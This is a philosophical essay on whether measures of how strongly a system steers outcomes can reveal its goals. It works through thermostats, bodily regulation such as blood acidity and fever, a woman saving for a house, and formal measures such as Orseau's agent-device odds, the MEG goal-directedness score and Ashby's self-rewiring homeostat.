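The reply fails when the means never needs to change. The electronics in the heating controller need a steady voltage, and a small regulator, which is itself a control loop, might hold it within 1% of 5 volts all winter. The room and water temperatures vary by more than that. If the strongest steering marked the goal, the heating system's goal would be a steady voltage, and a chess computer's would be a steady power supply. Taking a longer record doesn't help, because the voltage stays the same throughout.

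Human movement has layers too. In *Guidance of Visual Attention*, the philosopher Denis Buehler describes someone picking up an apple. To guide her hand, her motor system works out target positions for its parts, such as how far a finger should bend. He thinks that many of these targets belong only to the motor system and not to the person. Measurements might show that her finger reached its target angle very accurately, even though she wanted the apple and not that angle.

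### Which set point moves for which

In a cascade, a better test may be to change each target in turn and see whether the other changes with it. Turning the dial on the wall from 20°C to 22°C raises the water's target. Changing the water's target by hand leaves the dial where it was, and the outer loop soon moves the water's target back. An observer could learn from this that the water's target serves the room's, without knowing which of the two is held more tightly.

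Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* describes a related idea called retargetability. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change gives it a new target that it pursues just as robustly. Changing a few memory cells in a robot that is moving a vase could make it take the vase somewhere else. No microscopic change to a ball in a valley would make it settle somewhere else. A tree is in between, because giving its leaves a new shape would mean changing the genes in all its cells at once.

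Fever raises the body's set point, the temperature it regulates towards. A runner sweats at 38°C, but someone in the early stages of flu may shiver at that temperature because her set point is higher. When the fever breaks, she sweats at a temperature that made her shiver the day before. Many biologists think the extra heat helps the body fight infection. If so, the set point moves for the sake of something else, and body temperature isn't the ultimate goal of the regulation.

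In physiology, allostasis is regulation that adjusts its targets to upcoming demands instead of always returning to one fixed value. Blood pressure falls during sleep and rises with exertion, and a sprinter's heart speeds up before the starting gun. These changes make sense if blood pressure is a means of getting enough blood to the muscles and brain, but they would be failures if the body were defending one blood pressure for its own sake.

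The body may not have a temperature set point. The traditional view is that the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, compares the body's temperature with a single reference value. *Core Temperature Measurement*, a medical review, reports growing evidence that separate loops, each with its own sensors and responses, together produce a balance point. Sweating might start at one temperature and shivering at another, and the body would settle between them without storing the number 37 anywhere. Fever could then shift these thresholds. The test still works if it is used to find which thresholds change when something else does, but a steady temperature isn't enough to show that the body has a set point.

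Blood acidity is a harder case for the test. When acid builds up in the blood, a person breathes faster, and her carbon dioxide falls below its usual level as the pH recovers. Carbon dioxide changes to correct the acidity, while pH hardly changes to serve anything else, so acidity also ranks near the top on the better test. Yet there is a good explanation of what a steady pH is for. According to Merck Manuals, high concentrations of hydrogen ions change the shape and function of proteins, so a body with the wrong pH soon stops working. A means can therefore look like an end on this test if it is always needed at the same level, because it never moves.

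Arghal and colleagues could remove the locked door to show that their model's key was a means rather than a goal. A similar test isn't possible for a living body's regulation of its acidity, because nobody can remove the body's need for working proteins to see whether the regulation would stop.

### Livers and pupils

A steering measure doesn't neatly separate what a person controls from what her organs control, so we can't use it to answer the objection by saying that her lungs and kidneys control her blood acidity and she doesn't. In Filan's example, a woman without a liver couldn't earn anything, so her liver steers her bank balance upwards about as strongly as she does, but it would be absurd to say that her liver is trying to make money.

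Flint replies that the optimizing system is the person together with the economy around her, and that there may be no particular part of it that does the optimizing. The system needs her liver to work, but whether the liver does the optimizing is a question that "does not in general have an answer". He compares it to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting, or whether the fuel pump is what really makes a car move.

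A tree is his best example of a system that doesn't divide into a part that acts and a part that is acted on. It recovers from losing branches and can even regrow from a stump, but no part of it grows the rest. Its DNA doesn't qualify, because a strand of DNA does nothing without the machinery of the cell and the rest of the tree. Natural selection may explain why trees exist, but it doesn't act inside an individual tree to make it taller.

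This is a good answer to Filan, but it makes the location claim harder to defend. If we have to judge the whole person, her lungs and kidneys are part of her, and her steering is most concentrated on things like blood acidity. A defender of the location claim needs some way to exclude organs like the kidneys.

Retargetability helps a little. A car needs its fuel pump to move, but a small turn of the steering wheel changes where it goes, and no small change to the pump does that. Likewise, a small change in the saver's beliefs about house prices could make her save for a boat instead, while a small change to her liver would at most make her ill.

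Frankfurt drew a more direct distinction in "The Problem of Action" (1978). According to Di Nucci's *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (2013), Frankfurt calls behaviour purposive if something adjusts its course to make up for interference, and whatever explains the interference doesn't also explain the adjustment. A thermostat seems to meet both conditions. Cold weather explains why the house loses heat but not why the boiler comes on, since the same weather would chill a house without a thermostat and no boiler would start.

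Frankfurt then separates purposive movements that a person guides from those that some mechanism in her guides. His example is a person's pupils, which dilate when the light fades. This movement has a purpose and corrects itself, but a local process in the body guides it, so the pupils steer without giving the person a goal. The regulation of blood acidity looks like another case. If it is, the strongest steering in a person's body isn't her own, and the objection's second premise is false.

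Frankfurt also thinks that a person can guide something without doing anything to it. A driver coasting downhill may be happy with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls. She is still guiding the car, because she is ready and able to step in. If she never needs to, the car goes exactly where it would have gone without her, and a measure based on that comparison scores her steering at zero. Frankfurt's distinction therefore counts her as guiding the car despite that score, while it excludes some strong steering.

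It is harder to say what makes a mechanism count as the person's own guidance. In *Explicating agency*, Buehler points to the executive system, which coordinates other psychological systems in light of the person's goal. It switches between tasks, keeps relevant information in memory, assigns mental resources and suppresses distractions. A birdwatcher looking for a robin uses it when she searches the treetops, ignores a bright leaf and avoids places she has already checked. If a loud bang makes her turn, her attention shifts without her guiding it. Buehler argues only that this system constitutes people's capacity to guide their visual attention, though he suspects something similar holds for other actions.

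By this standard the saver guides her savings but not her kidneys. The standard also keeps some of the appeal of an outside test, because psychologists first identified the executive functions through behaviour. In one experiment, people have to look away from a light that suddenly appears, and their errors and delays show how well they can suppress the urge to look at it. But this is evidence about how her behaviour is organized, and the standard no longer depends on how small a set of outcomes she reaches.

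Some cases are hard to classify. A person's temperature depends on sweating and shivering, but also on what *Thermoregulatory Dysfunction in Parkinson’s Disease* calls a voluntary route, such as finding shade or changing clothes. A swimmer can hold her breath to stay under water longer, which lets carbon dioxide build up and makes her blood more acidic. On land, nobody can hold her breath until she dies, because she will gasp or faint and start breathing again. If the stronger steering were whichever wins such conflicts, the body's steering would be stronger than the swimmer's, but this wouldn't show that she had wanted to breathe out all along.

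### Whose goal is a set point?

Even when it is clear which mechanism does the steering, the goal may belong to something else. The If Anyone Builds It supplement warns against confusing levels of optimization. IBM's engineers built Deep Blue to beat Kasparov because they wanted scientific fame and promotions, while Deep Blue searched through chess moves. It would be a mistake to think the engineers did the searching or the machine wanted them to be famous. Similarly, an engineer chooses a thermostat's parts, and the thermostat switches a heater on and off.

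A set point of 20°C could therefore be evidence about the engineer, the householder or the thermostat. The engineer made the temperature adjustable but doesn't care which setting the householder picks. The householder chose 20°C because she likes it, or perhaps to save money. The thermostat keeps the room at that temperature. An observer who measured the room's temperature very precisely would learn the target but not whose goal it was.

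Several recent works attribute a machine's goal to people. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) classes the thermostat as a delegated system, not a delegated agent, because it only compares the current temperature with its set point and always switches immediately in response. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) distinguishes artefacts, whose ends are imposed by makers and sustained by users, from living things, whose ends are their own. A bed is for sleeping on because people made it and use it for that, while an oak grows and reproduces by its own nature.

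López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, give a biological version of this view. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurring behaviour, but a user or designer assigns the thermostat its function. In an organism, the parts help to maintain the organization that lets them keep working. For example, the kidneys keep the blood in a state in which kidneys can survive. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) similarly holds that an organism generates and maintains its own goal.

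The mathematics of regulation doesn't capture this difference. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) uses one definition for both a thermostat regulating a room and an organism regulating its own temperature. Self-regulation isn't enough either. A laptop's fan helps keep the laptop running by cooling the processor, but the laptop doesn't make new fans when old ones wear out, whereas a body replaces many of its own parts. López-Díaz and Gershenson treat internal purpose as one sign among several, and don't claim that it separates every organism from every possible machine.

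If they are right, the body's regulation does have a goal bearer, the organism, and serves the organism's continued existence. This partly supports the location claim, because strong steering inside a body is at least connected with a goal. But the claim is still wrong about which outcome is the goal, since a steady pH would be only a means to staying alive.

Survival isn't always the final goal of a body's regulation, either. Pacific salmon stop eating on their way upriver, spawn and die, so their regulation seems to serve reproduction in the end. According to the supplement, natural selection favoured genes whose chemistry kept organisms alive in past environments, and the same feedback loops can kill an organism in a new one. A person's goals can differ even more sharply from her body's. When a hunger striker is willing to die for a political cause, her body still breaks down fat and muscle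 to keep her blood sugar up and keep her alive.

### Measuring everything a person does

The best defence of the location claim is to measure what the whole person steers towards over her full range of action, rather than compare single variables in normal conditions. Saving for a house draws on nearly everything the saver can do. She works, cooks at home and gives up holidays for it, and she can change any of these if her rent rises or she loses her job. Her body has only a few ways to correct its pH, such as breathing faster and changing what her kidneys remove.

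A defender of the test can respond by including a working body in the baseline, just as gravity had to be included to stop rivers from scoring highly. The test then compares what happened with what would have happened if the same woman, with the same body, had made different decisions. Unless those decisions were very strange, her blood would have stayed near pH 7.4, so its acidity scores about zero. Her savings would have been very different, so they score well.

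This seems to be the right way to exclude the kidneys, but it requires already knowing that her decisions are hers and her kidneys' activity isn't. Frankfurt and Buehler give reasons for thinking so, but those reasons don't come from the measure. With an unfamiliar machine, an observer may not know which parts to leave in the baseline.

The defence also has trouble with means that she does choose. Suppose she is at her desk by nine on 220 working days a year. If she had made different decisions, she could have been almost anywhere, so the chance of finding her there on a given morning might have been one in a thousand. Each morning then scores about 10 bits, and the year scores about 2,200 if the mornings are independent. She buys the house only once, so by this measure she steers most strongly towards the desk, which she may not even like.

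The defender can reply that her full range of action includes what she would do in other situations. If she won the lottery, she would probably leave her job the same week and still buy the house, so counting such cases makes the desk look less like a goal. However, she would still steer towards some other means in almost every situation. Staying healthy, keeping out of prison and having some money usually help her get whatever she wants, so she would steer towards them even in many situations where she no longer wants a house.

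To separate a person's means from her ends, an observer has to find situations in which she can't keep both and see which she gives up. For example, she might save for five years, then empty the account to buy a house. The withdrawal is better evidence of what the money was for than the five years of steady deposits.

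## Do thermostats have goals after all?

The argument against the detection claim depends on the premise that a thermostat has no goals, but several well-known accounts of purpose imply that it has them. If a thermostat has even a tiny goal, it is not a counterexample, because the steering test correctly detected that goal.

### Purpose as feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argued that some machines have purposes of their own. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that could predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device wasn't a success, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback, the kind of correction a control loop makes.

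Rosenblueth and colleagues classify behaviour from the outside and ignore what an object is made of. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes from elsewhere, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, but they think voluntary action shows that purpose is real. Someone who decides to drink a glass of water chooses the drink but doesn't choose which muscles to contract, or in what order.

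Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow deny that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to be random. A clockmaker has a purpose in making a clock, but the clock's movement isn't directed toward any final condition. A gun works the same way whether someone aims it or fires it at random. A target-seeking torpedo is different because signals from the target correct its course.

Rosenblueth and colleagues don't mention thermostats. A heating system seems to qualify as teleological in their sense, since the remaining temperature error controls what it does. It would go in the same class as an amoeba, which follows a source without predicting where the source will move. The thermostat itself is a less clear case. It only controls energy that a boiler releases, and they call a soaring bird's flight passive because the energy stays outside the bird. A river doesn't qualify, since no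 signal from the sea alters its course.

Feedback can also fail. If a machine overshoots its target and then overcorrects, it may swing further each time and never reach it. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare such a machine to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When the patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The patient is obviously trying to drink, but an observer who measured only where the water went would find very little steering towards the mouth.

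### A little bit like wanting

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, is more liberal still. In his view, anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in quantity from what he calls the intentional stance really does have beliefs and desires. Taking this stance means assuming that the thing is rational, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. He contrasts this with predicting from physics, and with predicting from design, as people do when they look at how an alarm clock is set to tell when it will ring.

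The strategy works on people and, to some extent, on clams. It also works on a thermostat, which will turn off the boiler when it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough. Dennett doesn't take this example very seriously. He says you could credit a thermostat with half a dozen beliefs, but it has no concept of heat, and the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank. Still, he insists that there is "no magic moment" between a thermostat and a system that really represents the world. If engineers gave the thermostat eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, its states would gradually come to be about heat and that particular room.

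The If Anyone Builds It supplement takes a similar view of wanting. Yudkowsky and Soares think wantlike behaviour is integral to steering successfully, in amoebas and thermostats as well as in people. In their view, a thermostat's behaviour is a little like wanting, and behaviour becomes more wantlike as animals get better at learning and planning. They don't extend this to a falling rock, which, unlike a thermostat, doesn't adjust its behaviour to reach a particular destination.

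"Wantlike" is a cautious word, since something can resemble wanting without being wanting. But Yudkowsky and Soares also say that an AI wants whatever it will reliably steer towards. If the same standard applies to thermostats, this one wants the house to be between 70°F and 74°F.

*The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) explains why philosophers in the cybernetic tradition usually reject the idea that a thermostat's goal belongs to its engineer. They want to explain goals by how a system is organized, and appealing to the engineer's intentions would explain one kind of goal by another. A thermostat can also maintain a temperature that nobody intended. If a factory misprints the dial, a thermostat set to 20°C might hold the room at 25°C and bring it back to 25°C when someone opens a window.

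### Goals for everything

If it takes this little to have a goal, it is hard to see what doesn't have one. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* gives the example of a broken thermostat that sets the room to 20°C whatever its inputs. We can describe doing so as its goal, which it achieves perfectly.

The paper connects this to a standard result about inferring a system's rewards from its behaviour. If every outcome is worth zero, no action is better than any other, so whatever the system does is optimal. Because this hypothesis fits all possible behaviour, behaviour alone can't establish what a system's goals are. An observer needs some further principle to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones, and Abel and colleagues conclude that goal-directedness depends on an arbitrary choice of reference point. They think whether a system counts as adaptive also depends on such a choice. A working thermostat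 looks adaptive if we consider how its output changes when the room cools, but not if we consider the one fixed rule it always follows.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that such measurements show only how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of it. Their worry about fine distinctions between goals applies to thermostats too. The goal might be a room at 20°C, a room within a degree of 20°C, or a metal strip with a certain curve. In an ordinary winter, all three occur together. But if someone holds a warm lamp next to the thermostat, the heating stays off and the room gets cold. This suggests that the thermostat's goal, if it has one, concerns the strip, which most people wouldn't have guessed.

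Dennett answers the charge that, on his view, anything can have beliefs and desires. He imagines someone saying that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. The lectern does stay there, but we learn nothing from this description, because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its desires to fit. We can try the intentional strategy on anything, but whether it improves our predictions is an objective matter.

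This seems right, and it makes the word "arbitrary" much less worrying. The speed of a train depends on whether you measure it from the platform or from another train, but it isn't a matter of opinion. The comparison is imperfect because physicists know exactly how to convert speeds from one frame to another, while Abel and colleagues leave a mathematical definition of their frames to future work.

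Another way to avoid triviality is to define a goal by what a system would do in other circumstances. The broken thermostat would output 20°C whatever happened, while a working one would respond to an open window. Tugby considers this definition as a defence of the cybernetic theories that Bedau tested with his marble in a bowl. These theories have trouble explaining goals that a system fails to reach. In an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, a cat crouches at a mousehole but no mouse appears, so catching a mouse can't be what makes mice the cat's goal.

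Saying that the cat would have caught a mouse if one had appeared doesn't always work as a repair. Suppose that its owner would have brought out salmon at that moment, and that the cat would have lost interest in the mouse. Then it wouldn't have caught the mouse, although it was certainly waiting for one. Thermostats can have the same problem. If a fault would blow the fuse whenever the room fell below 19°C, the heating wouldn't come on in the cold, even though the thermostat was working perfectly on a mild afternoon.

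We could add that the cat's psychology has to stay the same, but something outside the cat might still get in the way. The test also wrongly counts cream as a goal of the cat's crouching at the mousehole, because the cat would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared. Finally, we could say that the cat would catch a mouse if there were no obstacles. But the list of possible obstacles is endless, and if an obstacle is just whatever stops the cat, the definition means only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it.

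Tugby points out that philosophers met the same difficulties when they tried to define properties such as fragility by what would happen if someone struck the object. Many now think fragility is a real property and that facts about what would happen are symptoms of it. He suggests considering the same view of goal-directedness.

None of this refutes the detection claim, which requires only that steering be evidence of goals, not that it define them. But Tugby's suggestion doesn't show whether a thermostat has the real property or only its symptoms, so it doesn't help a defender decide what to say about thermostats.

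### Two descriptions of one thermostat

Dennett's answer about the lectern makes prediction the test, and Yudkowsky proposed a similar but stricter one. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he says an observer must use some of the evidence to establish that an optimizer exists, what it prefers, and how powerful it is. The hypothesis that there is an optimizer is justified only if it then lets the observer predict enough of the remaining evidence to make up for the evidence already used. He also requires that no better description be available that avoids talk of optimization altogether.

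Here are two descriptions of the thermostat that keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F:

- **Device:** If the reading is below 70°F, close the heating switch. If it is above 74°F, close the cooling switch. Otherwise, leave both open.
- **Agent:** Do whatever keeps the reading between 70°F and 74°F, given that the heating switch raises it and the cooling switch lowers it.

The two descriptions of the thermostat are about equally long, and on an ordinary day they predict that it will switch the heating on and off at the same times. If someone opens a window in January, both imply that the heating will run for longer.

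The device description and the agent description give different predictions if an electrician accidentally swaps the wires, so that closing the heating switch starts the air conditioning. On a cold day, a system that did whatever kept the house warm would close the other switch. The thermostat still closes the heating switch, as the device description predicts, and the house gets colder. A defender of the agent description could say that the thermostat falsely believes the wires are where they used to be, but this makes the description longer, and the thermostat would have to keep that belief however much evidence there was against it.

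So the thermostat narrowly fails Yudkowsky's second condition. He says that describing a system as an optimizer works better than explaining its mechanism when we can disturb the system in too many ways to follow each one step by step, but can still predict a narrow final outcome. Kasparov's chess meets this condition, whereas we can predict a thermostat's steps as easily as its outcome.

The agent description does have one advantage: you can use it to predict tomorrow's indoor temperature almost at once, whereas with the device description you first have to work out how the house gains and loses heat. This is more useful to a householder than to an electrician. Yudkowsky accepts this kind of dependence on the observer. He calls his condition epistemic, and says that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to ascribe goals to human beings either, because it could model their brains as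 machinery.

Dennett imagines Martians who can predict the movement of every particle on Wall Street. They can foresee the exact motion of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. Dennett thinks they would still miss a real pattern unless they saw that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market.

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, uses this point against thermostats. He thinks we may explain behaviour by wants and beliefs only if doing so unites episodes that otherwise have little in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of one chemical. A single rule covers everything it does, so we have no reason to say that it wants food. Now suppose an animal responds to many different cues with many different movements, which have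 in common only that they usually bring it food. Then the notion of getting food explains behaviour that no simple rule could cover.

On this view a thermostat is like the creature with the tentacles. Bennett agrees with Dennett that goal-directedness is a matter of degree, but says that some things have none at all. These two claims are compatible, and Bennett's verdict seems the better one for the simple thermostat.

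### Putting odds on a goal

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the comparison between the two kinds of description into a calculation. They start with even odds that a system is an agent or a device, and then apply Bayes' rule:

probability of an agent = A / (A + D)

A is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over the goals it might have. D is the probability of the same behaviour if the system is a device, averaged over the rules it might follow.

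They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent tries to reach one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. A device chooses each move from its last move and what is in front of it, which allows about 280 trillion fixed rules. When the triangle went round in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they were about 940 to one that it was an agent. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the minimum 36, because that balloon was hard to reach by following a simple rule.

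In another run the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned back and went to another. The calculation favored the device explanation until it allowed for a change of mind, and then it strongly favored the agent explanation. That is the right result for cases like the woman saving for a house, who should still count as an agent if she decides to move abroad.

The results depend on which candidate goals are included. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, though Orseau and colleagues remark that one might be tempted to say it wanted to avoid walls. The calculation didn't test that description because the only candidate goals were the four balloons.

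They didn't run the calculation on a thermostat, but they discuss one and put it on a "knife edge", because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state. This position is odd because, under their formula, watching the thermostat can leave the odds unchanged. Suppose there is just one agent description and one device description, and both predict every click of the switch. Each click then changes A and D by the same factor, so the odds stay where they started. If we halve a description's starting weight for each extra bit of length, and the agent description is ten bits longer, the odds are 1,024 to one in favour of the device after the first reading and remain so however long the thermostat keeps perfect control.

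Each day that the house stays in the temperature band raises the thermostat's steering score without adding evidence that the thermostat is an agent, which is a serious problem for the detection claim.

Orseau and colleagues contrast the thermostat with part of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. One of AlphaGo's neural networks can play at a high level just by reacting to the board, without looking ahead. Describing the network mechanically would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but describing it as trying to win at Go takes only a few words. So the thermostat is a borderline case because its mechanism is as simple as its goal, not because it merely reacts.

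### How much a goal improves on chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also build on Dennett, but they drop the mechanical rival and compare a goal with pure chance. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Roughly, a system scores highly for a goal if the goal predicts its choices much better than random guessing would:

MEG = max over π′ of the average of Σ [log π′(choice | what the system observes) − log(1/n)]

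The sum runs over the system's decisions, n is the number of options at each one, and the average is over what the system actually does. Each π′ is a prediction of how something with this goal and a given level of skill would choose. To avoid assuming anything else about the system, MacDermott and colleagues make each prediction as random as that level of skill allows. For a single decision, this makes the probability of an option proportional to e^(β × its expected value). If β is zero, all options are equally likely, and as β rises, the better ones become more likely. The formula uses the β that best fits the system's behavior.

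In their example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. Predicting the mouse's move by chance scores −1 bit and the best prediction scores −0.72, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.28 bits. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a MEG of 1 bit.

An on/off thermostat is mathematically the same. If the room is too cold half the time and too warm the other half, and the thermostat always switches correctly, it scores 1 bit per decision. If it switched wrongly at random one time in ten, it would score 0.53 bits.

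MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG lies between zero, for a system that chooses at random, and the sum of log(n) over all decisions, where n is the number of options. An on/off device has two options, so it can score at most log₂(2), or 1 bit, per decision. A thermostat that can heat, cool or do neither can score at most log₂(3), or about 1.6 bits.

This limit doesn't ensure that thermostats score lower than people, because it depends only on the number of options, not on the kind of system choosing among them. When the saver decides each month whether to put money aside, she too can score at most 1 bit. MEG also adds up over decisions, so a system that decides more often can reach a higher total. A chess player with 30 legal moves at each turn can score at most 4.9 bits a move, or about 196 bits in a game of 40 moves. A thermostat that decides once a minute could pass that in under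 three and a half hours. It could match the saver's maximum for five years of monthly decisions, 60 bits, in an hour. Dividing each score by its maximum doesn't help either, since a thermostat that always switches correctly would get the highest possible score.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and larger problems leave room for more evidence. They don't claim that it measures how much of a goal something has. It also doesn't measure how much a system cares, because multiplying the value of every outcome by ten doesn't change the score.

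They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to get to the top right without stepping onto a cliff along the top row. Wind blows it one square too far upwards 30% of the time. The agent gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for landing on a cliff square, and loses 1 for landing on any other square.

In one experiment the agent moved at random some of the time. When this share rose from 10% to 50% and then 90%, its MEG for the true reward fell from 2.4 to 0.20 and then 0.008. (The paper uses natural logarithms, so one bit is 0.69.) In the other, the agent always played optimally, but the goal grew from one square to four. MacDermott and colleagues calculated MEG for the true reward, and also trained a small neural network to look for whichever goal fitted the agent's behaviour best:

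| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Their explanation is that success at an easier goal is weaker evidence that anything was aiming at it. The first column mostly fits this, although the score rises slightly from three squares to four. The second column stays high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked like something with a narrower and more demanding goal. In the top row, the best goal found scored lower than the true goal, which can happen because the search sometimes misses the best fit.

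Inferring a goal from behaviour can produce one that is too narrow. The agent in the bottom row was trying to reach any of four squares, but the goal that best fitted its behaviour was narrower. Similarly, a thermostat that always kept the house near the bottom of its temperature band in winter could seem to be aiming for 70°F rather than anywhere in the band.

MEG can also rate the broken thermostat as more goal-directed than a working one. Suppose the broken thermostat has twenty settings, the room always reaches the temperature it outputs, and it always outputs 20°C. This is the only optimal policy for the goal of a room at 20°C, so the broken thermostat scores log₂(20), or 4.3 bits, per decision. A working on/off thermostat can score at most 1. MacDermott and colleagues know that any system with fixed behaviour will look perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so they recommend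 measuring goals over other things, such as the state of the surroundings. That doesn't exclude the broken thermostat, because the temperature of a room is part of the surroundings. To exclude it, we have to bring back the mechanical rival and point out that "it always outputs 20°C" already describes the thermostat completely.

A thermostat with its heating and cooling wires swapped drives the house away from the comfortable band as fast as it can, yet it gets the same score for comfort as one that works. MacDermott and colleagues note that their measure gives the worst possible policy the same score as the best, because neither is likely to be an accident, and that adding a minus sign would fix this.

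Rajcic and Søgaard object that if there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse looking for cheese can't be told apart from one wandering about. MEG is then zero whatever the mouse does. A thermostat also scores zero for room temperature if someone disconnects the boiler, although the thermostat itself hasn't changed. MacDermott and colleagues can accept this, because they say a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't necessarily mean there isn't one.

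### What it costs to say yes

A defender of the detection claim can consistently maintain that thermostats have minimal goals. This makes the claim true of thermostats, but much less informative. If the steering test shows that a strange machine has goals, you have learned something that is also true of a fridge and a toilet cistern. You would still want to know whether the machine was more like them or more like a person, which the test was supposed to help you find out.

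Saying that goals come in degrees doesn't solve this, because steering strength doesn't measure those degrees. Dennett holds that a system gets closer to having real beliefs and desires as it gains more ways of sensing the world and acting on it. If systems had goals in proportion to their steering strength, the laboratory incubator, at 8.6 bits, would have twice as much of a goal as the thermostat and more than eight times as much as the woman saving for a house.

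The location claim is just as weak. MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem about what they call pseudo-terminal goals. If a system's decisions are connected to a later outcome only through an intermediate step, its MEG for the intermediate step is at least as high as for the outcome. So if the saver's monthly decisions are connected to the house only through her bank balance, her MEG for the balance will be at least as high as for the house. MEG therefore can't identify the house as what she really wants.

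A defender could account for the body by giving control loops small goals of their own. A steady blood pH would then be the goal of the loop that regulates it, and the house would be the woman's goal. But this works only if someone has already decided where to draw the boundary between the loop and the woman.

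## Does requiring flexible means exclude simple control loops?

In 1890 the psychologist William James compared iron filings with Romeo. The filings fly towards a magnet, but if someone covers its poles with a card, they press against the card forever instead of going round it. Romeo heads for Juliet just as directly, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way. The filings' path is fixed, so whether they reach the magnet depends on luck, whereas Romeo keeps the same end and changes his path as often as he needs to.

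James took the pursuit of future ends, together with a choice of means, as the sign that a mind is present. A defender of the steering test can add this as a requirement for having goals, so that strong steering shows a system has goals only if the system is also flexible. The woman saving for a house easily meets this requirement, while the thermostat seems more like the filings.

An observer can test for flexibility in several ways, which don't always give the same result. The observer can block the system's usual means, change its target and see whether it pursues the new one equally well, or reverse the effect of the system's actions so that what used to help now does harm.

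### Three tests for a thermostat

If the boiler breaks down in January, the thermostat keeps its heating switch closed, but no heat comes. The thermostat doesn't light a fire or phone an engineer, as the householder might, so it fails the first test.

But it is easy to give a heating system a second means of warming the house. Many heat pumps have a backup electric heating element that the controller turns on if the temperature falls a few degrees below the set point, so the house stays fairly warm even if the heat pump fails. It would be odd if adding a backup heater and a switch gave the system a goal it had lacked.

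The defender can reply that a flexible system has to find its new means, whereas the installer provided the backup heater. This distinction is reasonable but hard to apply from the outside. James describes an experiment in which a physiologist puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, and the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the physiologist amputates that foot, the frog often uses the left one instead. Some of James's contemporaries concluded that the first movement must have had a purpose, since a mere trigger for the right leg would never have moved the left. But the frog's spinal cord may contain something like a backup heater, a second response that starts when the irritation continues. An observer who sees only the wiping can't tell which explanation is right.

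The thermostat does much better when someone changes its target. If the householder turns the dial from 20°C to 22°C, it starts heating the room towards 22°C at once. This is retargetability, which Flint's robot has and his ball in a valley lacks. *The ground of optimization* suggests that retargetability may point to something like the concept of an agent, because we can direct a system towards our own goals if we can change its target without making it less robust.

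A thermostat does very well by this standard. A digital one might store 20 as the binary number 10100. Changing the last digit to 1 would set the target to 21°C, and changing the first to 0 would set it to 4°C. Both are tiny physical changes, and the thermostat would pursue either target as reliably as the old one. The saver is much harder to retarget, at least for anyone else, because she would probably go on wanting a house even if you told her to want a boat.

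Retargetability also has little to do with choosing well. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner applies the idea to how agents choose plans. In his example, a robot chooses between cherries, apples and bananas according to how much it values each. If we swap the values of the cherries and the apples, a retargetable procedure becomes as likely to pick apples as it was to pick cherries. Choosing the best fruit meets this condition, and so does choosing the worst, or choosing at random among those that are good enough. Turner says that learning by imitation doesn't meet it. So a robot that had learned to build houses by copying a carpenter might fail this test, even though a thermostat passes it.

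*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises another doubt about the test. The paper aims to identify which part of a system makes the decisions, and a changed outcome can't show this, because interfering with almost any part will change the outcome somehow.

The thermostat fails the third test because it keeps cooling a cold house when its wires are swapped. The metal strip bends further as the house gets colder, so the thermostat contains information that something is wrong, but no part of it responds by trying the other switch. A dial wouldn't help, nor would a backup heater whose effect was also reversed. Reversal therefore looks like the best of these tests for a defender who wants to exclude thermostats.

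### A machine that rewires itself

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine he called the homeostat, which passes the reversal test. Ashby (1948) wrote "Homeostat works" in *Volume 11 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*.

In *Design for a Brain* (1952), Ashby explains the homeostat's purpose by comparing it with an automatic pilot. If the plane rolls to the right, the automatic pilot moves the ailerons, the hinged flaps on the wings, to roll it back to the left. If a mechanic connects the ailerons in reverse, the automatic pilot makes every small roll bigger until the plane crashes. A homeostat in its place would also make the roll worse at first. But once the roll became large enough, the homeostat would start changing its own connections and continue until the plane was level again.

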